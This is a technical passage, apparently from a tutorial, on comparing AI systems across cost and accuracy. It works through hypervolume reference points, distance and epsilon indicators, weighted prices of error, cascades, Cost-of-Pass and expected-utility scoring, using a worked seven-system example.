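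Anyone can check directly whether one finite set is better than another, which takes at most 400 comparisons in each direction for two fronts of 20 systems each. Dominance doesn't show how much better one set is, or which of two incomparable sets to favour. Indicators are useful for these questions, but as Zitzler and colleagues point out, any answer depends on assumptions about what the decision maker wants. With hypervolume, much of what is assumed depends on the choice of reference point.

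### How the reference point can reverse a ranking

Suppose one training method produced the set P = {S2, S4} and another produced Q = {S1, S5}. All four systems are on the front, so the two sets are incomparable.

| Reference point | P = {S2, S4} | Q = {S1, S5} |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 30) | 3 × 10 + 7 × 18 = 156 | 11 × 0 + 0 × 20 = 0 |
| (100, 100) | 3 × 80 + 95 × 88 = 8,600 | 11 × 70 + 88 × 90 = 8,690 |

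P wins 156 to 0 at the nadir, and Q wins 8,690 to 8,600 at the distant point. For any reference point (r₁, r₂) at or beyond the nadir, P's lead is 210 − 2r₁ − r₂, so Q wins whenever 2r₁ + r₂ is more than 210. Raising the reference cost by a dollar adds buyers with large budgets, for whom only the most accurate system in each set matters. Q's lowest error is two points below P's, so Q gains two units on P. Raising the reference error by one point gains Q one unit, because its cheapest system costs a dollar less than P's. With a distant reference point, the comparison depends mostly on the cheapest and most accurate systems in each set.

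A distant reference point also makes the sets' scores similar. With the reference point at (100, 100), P covers 96.5 per cent of the box and Q covers 97.5 per cent, because most points in the box represent buyers who would accept almost any system.

This matters when researchers use the worst observed point as the reference point. If they compare only P and Q, that point is (12, 30) and P wins. If they add a third method whose only system costs 100 dollars and gets every task wrong, the point becomes (100, 100) and Q wins. A less extreme system at (95, 25) also reverses the order, because it moves the worst observed point to (95, 30), where Q wins by 1,660 to 1,650. It does so even though S4 is far cheaper and more accurate than the added system. The nadir avoids this particular problem because dominated systems do not affect it.

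The scale of a criterion can also decide which front has the larger hypervolume. Changing from dollars to cents multiplies every hypervolume by 100 but does not change the ranking, as long as we convert the reference point too. A logarithmic scale stretches the differences between low costs and compresses those between high costs, which can change the ranking. With the reference point at (50, 100) and costs in dollars, P has a hypervolume of 4,200 and Q has 4,190. If we replace each cost by its natural logarithm, Q has the larger hypervolume, at about 302 to P's 276.

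### Where to put the reference point

The rule of thumb "slightly worse than the nadir" has at least two versions. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, mention multiplying the nadir by a factor such as 1.1, but their own formula adds a tenth of the range instead:

rᵢ = maxᵢ + (maxᵢ − minᵢ)/10.

For the seven systems, the first version gives (13.2, 33) and the second gives (13.1, 32). The second is safer because the first fails when the nadir is negative. If someone negated accuracy in order to minimise it, S1's 70 per cent accuracy would give a nadir of −70, and multiplying by 1.1 would give −77. That corresponds to an error of 23 per cent, which is better than the nadir's 30 per cent, so S1 would be excluded.

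A more principled rule follows from a simple case. Suppose that the scores have been rescaled so that the ideal is 0 and the nadir is 1, and that μ systems lie at equal distances on a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Neighbouring systems differ by 1/(μ − 1) on each criterion. Each inner system therefore contributes a square with sides of that length. Each end contributes a rectangle with sides of 1/(μ − 1) and r − 1, where r is the reference value on both criteria. All the contributions are equal when

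r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1).

Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues recommend this value for two criteria in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Performance Comparison*. With five systems, it is 1.25. At 1.1, each end system would contribute only 40 per cent as much hypervolume as an inner system, and at 1.5 it would contribute twice as much. They also cite a theorem by Brockhoff that the set with the largest possible hypervolume includes both ends of a straight front only if r is at least the recommended value.

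For the five systems on the example front, the rule gives a reference point of (14.75, 35), and the hypervolume is 283.75. S1 contributes 5, S5 contributes 5.5, and the other three contribute 20, 4 and 28. The contributions differ because the front is neither straight nor evenly spaced.

For m criteria, Ishibuchi and colleagues treat the systems as if they were evenly spaced on a triangular grid and use r = 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of intervals along each side. H is the largest whole number for which the binomial coefficient C(H + m − 1, m − 1) is no more than μ, the number of systems. With three criteria, 91 systems give H = 12 and r = 1.083, while seven systems give H = 2 and r = 1.5. The customary 1.1 is therefore right for 11 systems on two criteria or 66 on three, but too close to the front for a short list scored on several criteria. In a simulation with 50 points and five criteria,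 where the formula gives about 1.33, the best-scoring set at r = 1.1 left part of the front uncovered.

Ishibuchi and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference point matters on several known three-criterion fronts. For each front, they compared seven sets of 91 points and recorded which set had the largest hypervolume. One set covered the front evenly, three had more points near the centre, and three had more near the edges.

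| Reference value | Flat triangular front | Flat inverted front | Curved inverted front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1.04 | even | towards the centre | strongly towards the centre |
| 1.06 to 1.10 | even | even | strongly towards the centre |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | even | towards the edges | towards the centre |
| 1.6 to 2.0 | even | strongly towards the edges | even |

On the triangular front, only the three corners have the worst value on any criterion, so the reference point affects only their contributions. On the inverted front, every point along the edges has the worst value on at least one criterion. These points contribute nothing when the reference point is the nadir, and their contributions grow as it moves away. The effect grows with the number of criteria. In a grid of 1,001 points on an inverted front with five criteria, only the 126 inner points contributed when the reference point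 was the nadir. With a reference value of 1.5, each corner contributed 625 times as much as an inner point.

The recommended value of 1.083 gave the even set the larger hypervolume on the flat inverted front but not on the curved one, and Ishibuchi and colleagues advise special care with fronts of that kind. They found a similar dependence on the reference point outside artificial test fronts, in a packing problem and in the design of a car for side impacts. The abstract of *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* also warns that hypervolume can be larger for an uneven set than for a more uniform one.

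Friedrich and colleagues judge the placement by a different standard. They ask by what factor one would have to improve a set of μ points so that, for every point on the front, some member of the set is at least as good on both criteria. A factor of 1 would be perfect. They then find the set with the largest hypervolume for each reference point and work out its factor. Their criteria are maximised, so a worse reference point has smaller values. For ten points on the straight front from (1, 2) to (2, 1), the results are:

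| Reference value on both criteria | Position | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | on the front itself | 1.333 |
| 1 | nadir | 1.048 |
| 30/31 ≈ 0.968 | slightly beyond the nadir | 1.033 |
| 8/9 ≈ 0.889 or less | further out | 1.038 |

The smallest factor that any ten points can achieve is 31/30, or about 1.033, so the third placement is optimal. Friedrich and colleagues obtain a similar result for curved fronts of the form y = c/x between 1 and c. For μ points on such a front, the best reference value is c^(−1/(2μ)), which is about 0.966 when μ = 10 and c = 2.

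Friedrich and colleagues' best point on the straight front lies about 3 per cent of the range beyond the nadir, whereas Ishibuchi and colleagues' formula gives 11 per cent, which is exactly the 8/9 in the last row. The rules differ because Ishibuchi and colleagues want the ends of the front to count as much as the middle, while Friedrich and colleagues want to leave no part of the front badly covered and do not insist on including the ends. Choosing one rule over the other changes the factor by only about half a percentage point here. But a good reference point does not make hypervolume a good measure of coverage on every front. When Friedrich and colleagues stretched one criterion on some other curved fronts, the set with the largest hypervolume became much worse than the best possible one, apparently without limit.

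No formula for the reference point guarantees that the best set will include the ends of a curved front. According to Ishibuchi and colleagues, Auger and colleagues showed that both ends can be missing even when the reference point is very far away. They also found that the spacing of the best set depends only on the slope of the front. All these results assume an optimiser that can place points anywhere on a known front. An evaluator has only the systems that somebody has built, and competing sets often differ in size, so no single value of μ fits them all. The theory therefore supports placing the reference point a moderate distance beyond the nadir and checking whether the winner changes at other distances.

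A reference point close to the front also works poorly when methods differ greatly in quality. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on large problems, the weaker algorithms' solutions could all fall outside the region bounded by the reference point, leaving only the best algorithm with a hypervolume above zero. To avoid this, they generated random solutions, kept the non-dominated ones and placed the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the nadir of those. Every method that clearly beats random search then gets a positive score, but the distant reference point gives more weight to the ends of each set, as the comparison of P and Q showed.

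### Computing hypervolume with many criteria

Sorting and adding strips is fast with two criteria, but overlapping regions are much harder to add up in higher dimensions. Shang and colleagues note that exact computation is #P-hard in the number of criteria, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method stays fast as the number of criteria grows. For n points and d criteria, Friedrich and colleagues list the best running times as proportional to n log n when d is at most three, n^((d−1)/2) log n when d is four to six, and n^((d+2)/3) when d is seven or more.

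For 50 systems and ten criteria, the last formula gives about six million steps, which a computer finishes quickly. With 20 criteria, it gives roughly three trillion. Running time is therefore rarely a problem when scoring a few finished sets on a handful of criteria. It becomes a problem much sooner in optimisation algorithms, because many of them recompute hypervolumes each time they replace a candidate.

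The simplest approximation is to pick random points in the box and count how many the set covers. For the seven systems with the reference point at the nadir, the set would cover about 73 per cent of the points, and multiplying that share by 220 gives the estimate. With 1,000 points, the standard error is about 3, which is too large to distinguish the full front (160) from P (156) if each set has its own sample. With 100,000 points, it falls to about 0.3.

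Shang and colleagues propose a different approximation for the contribution of a single system. They draw lines from the system in many directions, ending each line where it leaves the region that only this system covers. They then raise the lengths to a power and average the results. In tests with five and ten criteria on sets of 100 to 500 points, the method was better at finding the system with the smallest contribution, which some optimisation algorithms discard, than random sampling or an older method that draws lines across the whole region.

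### Distances and margins instead of volumes

Other indicators need no reference point, but most of them need a target set Z of points on the true front or a good approximation to it. Inverted generational distance, or IGD, is the average distance from each target point to the nearest member of the set:

IGD(A) = (1/|Z|) Σ min d(z, a),

where the sum runs over all z in Z, the minimum is over all a in A, and d is ordinary straight-line distance. A small value means that the set comes close to every part of the target.

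IGD can contradict dominance. Suppose the target is the five systems on the example front. S5, at (12, 10), dominates a new system at (12, 14), yet S5 alone has an IGD of 10.85 and the new system alone has a better IGD of 10.12. The new system is closer to S1, S2 and S3 because its error rate is more like theirs, and IGD includes the distance from a target point even when a system is more accurate than that point.

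The corrected form, IGD+, counts only the criteria on which the system is worse than the target point. It replaces d with

d⁺(z, a) = √(Σᵢ max(aᵢ − zᵢ, 0)²).

S5 now scores 7.2 and the new system 8.06, so the order is right. If one system weakly dominates another, none of its differences aᵢ − zᵢ is larger than the other's, so it is no farther from any target point. IGD+ therefore never ranks a better set behind a worse one, but it can give both the same score. Systems at (1, 9) and (1, 8) would both score 0 in the example, because each is at least as good as every target point on both criteria. This is a limitation in machine learning, where new systems often surpass the best earlier ones.

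The older generational distance instead averages the distance from each member of the set to its nearest target point. It too can contradict dominance, as Zitzler and colleagues show with a front of two points, (1, 0) and (0, 10). A system at (2, 5) is about 5.1 from the nearest target point, while one at (3, 9) is only about 3.2 away despite being worse on both criteria. IGD averages over every target point, but with many criteria, according to Ishibuchi and colleagues, the set with the lowest IGD can be much less diverse than one that covers the entire front.

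The additive epsilon indicator compares two sets directly, so it needs neither a target nor a reference point. It is the smallest amount ε that one must add to every score in B so that A weakly dominates the result:

ε(A, B) = max over b in B of [ min over a in A of [ maxᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ] ].

A is better than B exactly when ε(A, B) ≤ 0 and ε(B, A) > 0. To find ε(P, Q), we compute the margin P needs to cover each member of Q. S2 costs a dollar more than S1 and is more accurate, so the margin for S1 is 1. S4 has an error two points higher than S5 and costs less, so the margin for S5 is 2. Therefore ε(P, Q) = 2, the larger of the two. Q needs a margin of 10 to cover S2 and 7 to cover S4, so ε(Q, P) = 10. Both values are positive, so the sets are incomparable, but P comes much closer to covering Q than Q does to covering P.

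| Indicator | P | Q | Ahead | Can it contradict dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume at (12, 30) | 156 | 0 | P | no, but it can tie |
| Hypervolume at (100, 100) | 8,600 | 8,690 | Q | no |
| IGD | 4.29 | 5.47 | P | yes |
| IGD+ | 0.8 | 5 | P | no, but it can tie |
| Additive epsilon against the other set | 2 | 10 | P | no |

Lower values are better for the last three indicators, and the two distance measures again use the five systems on the front as the target. Like hypervolume on a logarithmic scale, all three would change if the criteria were rescaled, because they treat a dollar as equal to a percentage point. Zitzler and colleagues also define a multiplicative version of epsilon, which uses ratios instead of differences and so gives the same result in dollars and cents. P and Q are much closer on that version. P covers Q with a factor of 2 allowed on every score, and Q covers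 P with a factor of 2.4.

Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicators for general comparisons because they can show whether one set is better, are quick to compute and have a clear meaning. But the indicators record only the largest gap between two sets, so a set with one large gap scores the same as a set with many. They also need two values for every pair of sets, so a comparison of ten methods would produce 90 numbers instead of ten.

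## Weights and prices as an alternative to the front

Hypervolume and the other indicators score whole sets of systems, but Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that decision makers in many business settings are looking for a single solution. The front doesn't show which system to choose. It leaves five of the seven systems as candidates, and adding criteria usually makes the list longer.

A buyer who picks one of the five systems makes a trade-off anyway. Someone who prefers S4 to S2 pays three dollars more per task to avoid eight errors in every 100 tasks, or $37.50 per error avoided. That makes sense only if an error costs the buyer at least $37.50. The strongest argument against stopping at the front is that buyers should openly state the price they put on an error, so colleagues can check and dispute it, and then calculate which system is best at that price.

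### Weighted sums and supported points

The simplest way to turn several scores into one number is a weighted sum,

w₁f₁(A) + … + wₘfₘ(A),

where the weights are positive and the system with the smallest total wins. The winner is always on the front. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, prove this in much the same way as the earlier argument about total scores: any system that dominated the winner would have a smaller total. A weight of zero removes the guarantee, because a dominated system can then tie with the winner.

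The converse is false, because some systems on the front don't have the lowest total under any positive weights. With two criteria, only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can give cost a weight of 1 and error a weight of p, in dollars per percentage point. S3 then has a total of 4 + 16p, which is lower than S2's total of 2 + 20p only if p is above 0.50, and lower than S4's total of 5 + 12p only if p is below 0.25. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so S3 never has the lowest total, although no system dominates it.

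*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) calls a solution supported if it has the smallest weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. S1, S2, S4 and S5 are supported and S3 is not. Other definitions exist, but they are all equivalent for combinatorial problems with two criteria, according to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026).

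A graph of cost against error shows why. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, like the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Its lower-left edge runs in straight lines from S1 to S2 to S4 to S5, and S3 lies above the line from S2 to S4. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) explains that supported points lie on the boundary of the hull and unsupported points lie inside it. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) also separates supported points at the corners from those along the edges. A system at (3.5, 16) would lie on the edge between S2 and S4, so it would tie with them when p is 0.375 and lose at every other value of p.

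Support, like dominance, depends on which systems are compared. If S4 were left out, S3 would be a corner of the hull and would win for any p between 0.50 and about 1.33.

### The Chebyshev rule

Another rule, the weighted Chebyshev rule, can select S3. It takes each system's distance from the ideal point z on each criterion, multiplies it by a weight, and uses the largest result as the system's score:

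maxᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ(A) − zᵢ).

The smallest score wins. The ideal point of the example is (1, 10). With a weight of 2 on cost and 1 on error, the scores are:

| System | 2 × (cost − 1) | 1 × (error − 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| S2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| S3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| S5 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

These weights make S3's two weighted distances equal, and the same recipe works for any other system on the front. A rival could match the resulting score only by being at least as good on every criterion, and a non-dominated system has no such rival unless the scores are identical. (S1 and S5 each have a distance of zero, so for them one measures from a point slightly better than the ideal.)

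The Chebyshev rule can also produce ties with dominated systems. With weights of 2.4 and 1, a system at (4, 17) would score 7.2, the same as S3. Adding a small multiple of the sum of the distances breaks such ties, which is why Zheng and Wang's formula includes the α term.

Chebyshev weights are harder to interpret than prices. In the table, S2's score depends only on its error, so cutting its price from two dollars to one would not improve the score, even though most buyers would value the discount. The Chebyshev rule is more useful for exploring a front than for expressing what a buyer wants. Ceyhan describes a 1983 procedure by Steuer and Choo that uses it this way, showing the user a sample of points found with different Chebyshev weights and then narrowing the range of weights around the user's favourite.

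### Mixing two systems at random

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that nobody needs S3. A buyer could send each task to S2 with probability 0.4 and to S4 with probability 0.6. The average cost would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = $3.80 and the average error rate 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 12 = 15.2 per cent, both lower than S3's. By changing the probabilities, the buyer can reach any point on the line between S2 and S4. The same argument applies to every unsupported system, though with more than two criteria the mixture may need more than two systems.

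The argument also has a formal version in reinforcement learning, where a system uses rewards to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2009 result by Vamplew and colleagues that mixtures of supported policies are enough to build the whole front if random mixing is acceptable. When there are finitely many states and actions, a finite set of policies is enough, even though the front usually contains infinitely many.

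Mixing suits a large stream of small tasks, where the buyer cares about the monthly bill and the total number of errors. Hayes and colleagues describe cases where it is unacceptable. Patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. A dam controller with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir would be intolerable, however good its other outcomes.

They relate this to whether people benefit from the average result or from each single result. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if the average is good, while one who is fined for every late arrival needs to arrive on time every day. Likewise, a buyer who can spend an average of four dollars per task can use the mixture of S2 and S4, but one who can't spend more than four dollars on any task cannot, because 60 per cent of the tasks would cost five. S3 is the most accurate system within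 that limit.

Setup work and memory use do not average out either. The buyer has to install and test both systems, and a device that keeps both in memory always needs room for both.

A buyer who can tell which tasks are difficult can do better than random mixing. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, study cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the task to a larger one if it is unsure. They give the error rate of a cascade as

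(1 − d) e_small + d e_large + Cov(D, E_large) − Cov(D, E_small),

where d is the share of tasks passed on, e is a model's error rate, D is 1 for tasks passed on and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 when a model would be wrong. The first two terms are the error rate of a random mixture. The covariances measure how far the small model passes on the tasks that each model would get wrong.

Suppose S2 passes 40 of every 100 tasks to S4, including 16 of the 20 that S2 would get wrong, and S4 gets nine of those 40 wrong. The cascade makes 13 errors, four from S2 and nine from S4, compared with 16.8 if the 40 tasks were chosen at random. It costs 2 + 0.4 × 5 = $4 per task, because S2 attempts every task, whereas the random mixture costs $3.20. At (4, 13), the cascade dominates S3 and lies beyond the original hull, where no random mixture can lie.

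### Putting the weights in dollars

Zellinger and Thomson propose weights with a definite meaning. Each answer from a language model earns the reward

r = −(C + λ_L L + λ_E E),

where C is its cost in dollars, L is the latency, or waiting time, and E is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The price of latency, λ_L, is what the user would pay to save a second. The price of error, λ_E, is the smallest sum for which the organisation using the model would accept an error. A further term can charge for questions that the system declines to answer. The best model is the one with the highest average reward.

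If we ignore latency, the calculation for the seven systems requires only the extra cost and the errors avoided at each step along the hull:

| Step | Extra cost per task | Errors avoided per task | Worthwhile if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S2 | $1 | 0.10 | $10 |
| S2 to S4 | $3 | 0.08 | $37.50 |
| S4 to S5 | $7 | 0.02 | $350 |

S1 is therefore best below $10 per error, S2 from $10 to $37.50, S4 from $37.50 to $350, and S5 above that. S3 is never best. It comes closest at $37.50, where its total cost per task, including errors, is $10, compared with $9.50 for S2 and S4. A buyer often needs only a rough price per error, since S4 is best over a more than ninefold range. When the price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best model at each of many possible prices.

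The test of the method used 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three of the models tested were trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three were not (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models). The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but each answer cost 10 to 100 times as much and took up to ten times as long.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the price of error at which the reasoning models become worthwhile. When latency is free, the figure is $0.01 in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but $0.20 in the results section. When latency costs $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results section. The higher figures are probably the ones to use, because they come with the detailed analysis. Even $0.20 is very low, since an error that makes a person redo five minutes of work costs more than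 that at almost any wage.

The free-latency figure also compares the average reward of the three reasoning models with the average of the other three, but users choose individual models. Qwen3 cost less than a ninth as much per output token as DeepSeek R1, so the threshold for the best single model could be quite different. The figures reflect the models and prices of June 2025, and both have changed a great deal since.

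Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available. That advice depends on answers being cheap, and the answers in their study cost at most about ten cents each. In the seven-system example, the most accurate system costs $12 per task, so the advice would be wrong for any buyer for whom an error costs less than $350.

In Zellinger and Thomson's results on cascades, using Qwen3 alone was generally better than putting a smaller model in front of it once an error cost more than $0.10 and latency cost nothing. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was better than Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when an error cost $10,000, because Llama was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. Llama also graded all the answers, which may have inflated its results, although they think the effect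 was small because the grader was given the correct solutions.

### How far the theorems go

Zellinger and Thomson's first theorem states that trying every combination of prices recovers the entire front. A system that is best at positive prices is always on the front. The converse, that every system on the front is best at some set of prices, requires a regularity condition. Whenever a system is the cheapest within certain limits on error and latency, some set of prices must also select it. A short list of models need not satisfy this condition. For example, S3 is the cheapest system with an error rate of at most 16 per cent, but no price selects it.

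Zellinger and Thomson answer that fronts of language models tend to be convex because users can route questions between models at random. Once these mixtures count as systems, S3 is no longer on the front, which removes the difficulty with it. But at $37.50 per error, every mixture of S2 and S4 ties for first place, and a search that records one winner per price would miss nearly all of them.

The second theorem compares two families of systems, A and B, but its printed conclusion is reversed. It states that if A's best reward is at least as high as B's at every price, then no point on A's front dominates any point on B's. The proof supports the conclusion that no point on B's front dominates any point on A's. If A contained only (1, 10) and B only (2, 20), A would have the higher reward at every price and would also dominate B, which contradicts the printed version.

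The corrected version still needs the regularity condition. Suppose A consists of S2, S3 and S4, and B is a single system at (3.8, 15.8). At every price, either S2 or S4 has a higher reward than B's system, but B's system dominates S3. A higher reward at every price therefore shows that every buyer with a linear price of error can do at least as well with A, but some of A's systems may still be dominated.

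### Estimating the price of an error

For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson derive a price of error from malpractice suits. They take an average payout of $500,000 and estimate that two thirds of suits follow a real error, that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The expected payout per error is then

500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

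The paper introduces this estimate as "about $1,000", but its own calculation gives $333. The difference would change the choice in the example, since $333 favours S4 and $1,000 favours S5. Both figures also leave out most of the harm, because they count only what an error costs the doctor or insurer in court and so exclude harm to patients who never sue.

Setting a single price per error also counts all errors as equally harmful. If S5's errors were on average 20 per cent more harmful than S4's, its ten errors would do as much damage as S4's twelve, and no price per error would justify paying seven dollars more for S5.

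Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, instead give each of 15,000 questions its own price. Language models looked at four questions at a time and chose the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and a statistical model turned these choices into a cost L for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L. Half the questions have no proper answer, and refusing one of those also earns 1 point, while a needless refusal loses 2. A model that is correct with probability p should therefore answer when

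p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1).

If the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, the system should answer only when it is at least 73 per cent sure, and this threshold rises to 94 per cent if the penalty is 50.

Among the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested, accuracy was a poor guide to the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61 per cent, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 0.735 to 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score, 0.823, with an accuracy of 62 per cent. Much of this comes from how often the models refused unanswerable questions, which was 62 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92 per cent for Gemini. Unequal prices for mistakes also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini in subjects where the price is low and lost more where it is high.

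### Cost-of-Pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy without asking anyone for a price of error. They divide the expected cost of an attempt, C, by the probability of success, R:

v = C / R.

If attempts are independent, a system needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed once, so v is the expected cost of a correct answer. With the average scores in the example, v is $1.43 for S1, $2.50 for S2, $4.76 for S3, $5.68 for S4 and $13.33 for S5. No system that costs more than $1.43 per attempt could beat S1 on this measure, even if it never made a mistake.

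Rewriting the formula as v = C + (1 − R)v shows the reason. This is a weighted sum in which the price of an error is v itself, the cost of trying again until the system succeeds. For S1 that is $1.43, far below the $10 at which S2 becomes the better choice. This price assumes that the buyer can recognise every failure for free, suffers no harm from it and has time to retry. That may be realistic for a program that has to pass a complete set of tests, but not for a diagnosis. If checking each answer cost $50, the formula would become (C + 50)/R, and S4 would be cheapest at $62.50, compared with $72.86 for S1. Erol and colleagues explain how to add such costs, but their main results omit them.

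Zellinger and Thomson criticise the assumption of independent attempts. A model that fails on a question often fails on it again, so its average accuracy does not predict how many attempts it needs. This is a good objection to the calculation above but a weaker one to the results of Erol and colleagues, who estimate the success rate separately for each problem from eight attempts. If all eight fail, the estimated cost is infinite, and the buyer hires a human expert instead.

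The expert's fee then acts as the price of an error. Suppose each of our systems always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the buyer knows which are which, and an expert charges $58, which is Erol and colleagues' estimate for one question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. The average cost is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 58 = $18.10 with S1 and 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 58 = $11.36 with S4, the lowest of the seven. When they replaced American wages with Indian ones, the results shifted slightly towards cheaper, less accurate models.

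Erol and colleagues also found that random guessing can beat real models on their measure. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer the multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond at random. This cost $0.00021 per correct answer, while the best real model, OpenAI's o1, cost $8.07. A model that keeps guessing among four options will eventually get every question right, and the formula assumes that the buyer will recognize a correct answer when it appears. They suggest excluding such systems, charging for failures or requiring several successes in a row.

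### Scoring a set by its expected utility

Prices can also rank whole sets of systems, which was the purpose of hypervolume. Hayes and colleagues recommend judging a set by how well it serves its likely users. They describe each user by a utility function u, which turns a list of scores into one number, and define the expected utility of a set A as

EUM(A) = average over u of [ max over a in A of u(a) ].

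Each user picks the best member of the set, and the average covers a chosen distribution of users.

Their main objection to hypervolume is that its units have no practical meaning, so a user can't tell what an increase is worth. An extra system at the far end of the front can add a large volume even if hardly anyone wants it, while a valuable system close to existing ones adds little. An unsupported system also increases hypervolume even when all users have linear preferences. In the example, S3 adds 4 to the hypervolume but nothing to the expected utility, whatever the distribution of prices.

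Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated reservoir, where a learning algorithm had to balance floods against water shortages. At one point in training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent. This is weak evidence because both percentages depend on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward would change the first percentage, and moving the reference point would change the second. Over the whole run, the two measures followed similar trends.

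*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both measures and points out that expected utility needs no reference point. It does need a distribution of users, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of reference point. The following table gives the average of cost plus price times error rate for the sets P = {S2, S4} and Q = {S1, S5} when each buyer chooses the better system in the set. Lower is better.

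| Buyers' prices of error, spread evenly | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | $10.44 | $13.98 |
| $0 to $1,000 | $64.94 | $61.70 |

P is better for the first group of buyers and Q for the second, much as the distant reference point reversed their order by hypervolume. The advantage of expected utility is that people can use evidence to argue about the distribution, for example by asking buyers what an error costs them. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that this measure needs a good distribution. They also describe an alternative, the largest loss any user suffers from having only this set instead of the full front. For prices up to $100, that loss is $1 for P and $5.90 for Q. For prices up to $1,000, P's loss rises to $13 and Q's stays at $5.90.

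### Reasons to keep the front

The simplest argument for the front is that prices differ between users. No single price suits both hospitals and people sorting photographs, so a comparison that ranked systems at $20 per error would mislead both. Preferences also change over time. Hayes and colleagues mention military purchasing, where a new government may want a different balance from the government that ordered the equipment. If the whole front is available, the new government can choose again without starting from scratch.

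Another objection is that engineers who choose the weights would be guessing at the preferences of the people affected. A combined score can also hide the reasons for a decision. If a household robot breaks a vase, telling its owner that avoiding the vase would have lowered the score by 3.451 explains little. The owner learns more from hearing that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and can then disagree with either that estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog over saving the vase.

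Hayes and colleagues note that many people find it unacceptable to add ethical and economic considerations together in a single sum, and it may be impossible to express fairness between several people in that way. A buyer can set a limit on a harm instead of pricing it. If a regulator allowed only systems with an error rate of at most 16 per cent, S3 would be the cheapest legal choice, but a shortlist of only supported systems would have excluded it.

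A front can still depend on prices, since one of its criteria is often a cost in dollars. *AvalancheBench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, compares the front for monetary cost with one for the resources each configuration uses. The two fronts differed in three cases. In one, a configuration with Anthropic's Opus model used fewer resources than another but was off the monetary front at current prices.

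Buyers who can't name a price may still be able to answer questions about particular trade-offs. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish between stating preferences before a search, during it, and after seeing the front. Ceyhan describes a 1976 method by Zionts and Wallenius that works out suitable weights from a user's choices between pairs of options. For our example, two questions are enough if the buyer's preferences are linear. The first is whether reducing errors from 20 per cent to 12 is worth three dollars more per task. If the buyer says yes, the second is whether reaching 10 per cent is worth another seven dollars, which decides between S4 and S5. If the buyer says no, the second is whether going from 30 per cent to 20 is worth one dollar, which decides between S1 and S2.

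## Dominance across many criteria and many data sets

Many evaluations use more than two criteria and more than one data set, and dominance then settles fewer comparisons. With more criteria, a system is more likely to beat its rival on at least one, in which case the rival can't dominate it. More data sets have the same effect if the rival must win on every one.

### How fast fronts grow

Suppose that n systems have independent random scores on d criteria, with no ties, and let E(n, d) be the expected number of systems on the front. With one criterion only the best system is on it, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more criteria,

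E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n.

If we sort the systems from best to worst on one criterion, only those ahead of the i-th can dominate it, so it is on the front exactly when none of them dominates it on the other d − 1 criteria. On average, E(i, d − 1) of the first i systems are non-dominated on those criteria. Each of the i is equally likely to be one of them, so the i-th system is on the front with probability E(i, d − 1)/i.

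For 100 systems and two criteria, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Repeating the calculation gives the other values:

| Number of criteria | Expected front among 100 systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

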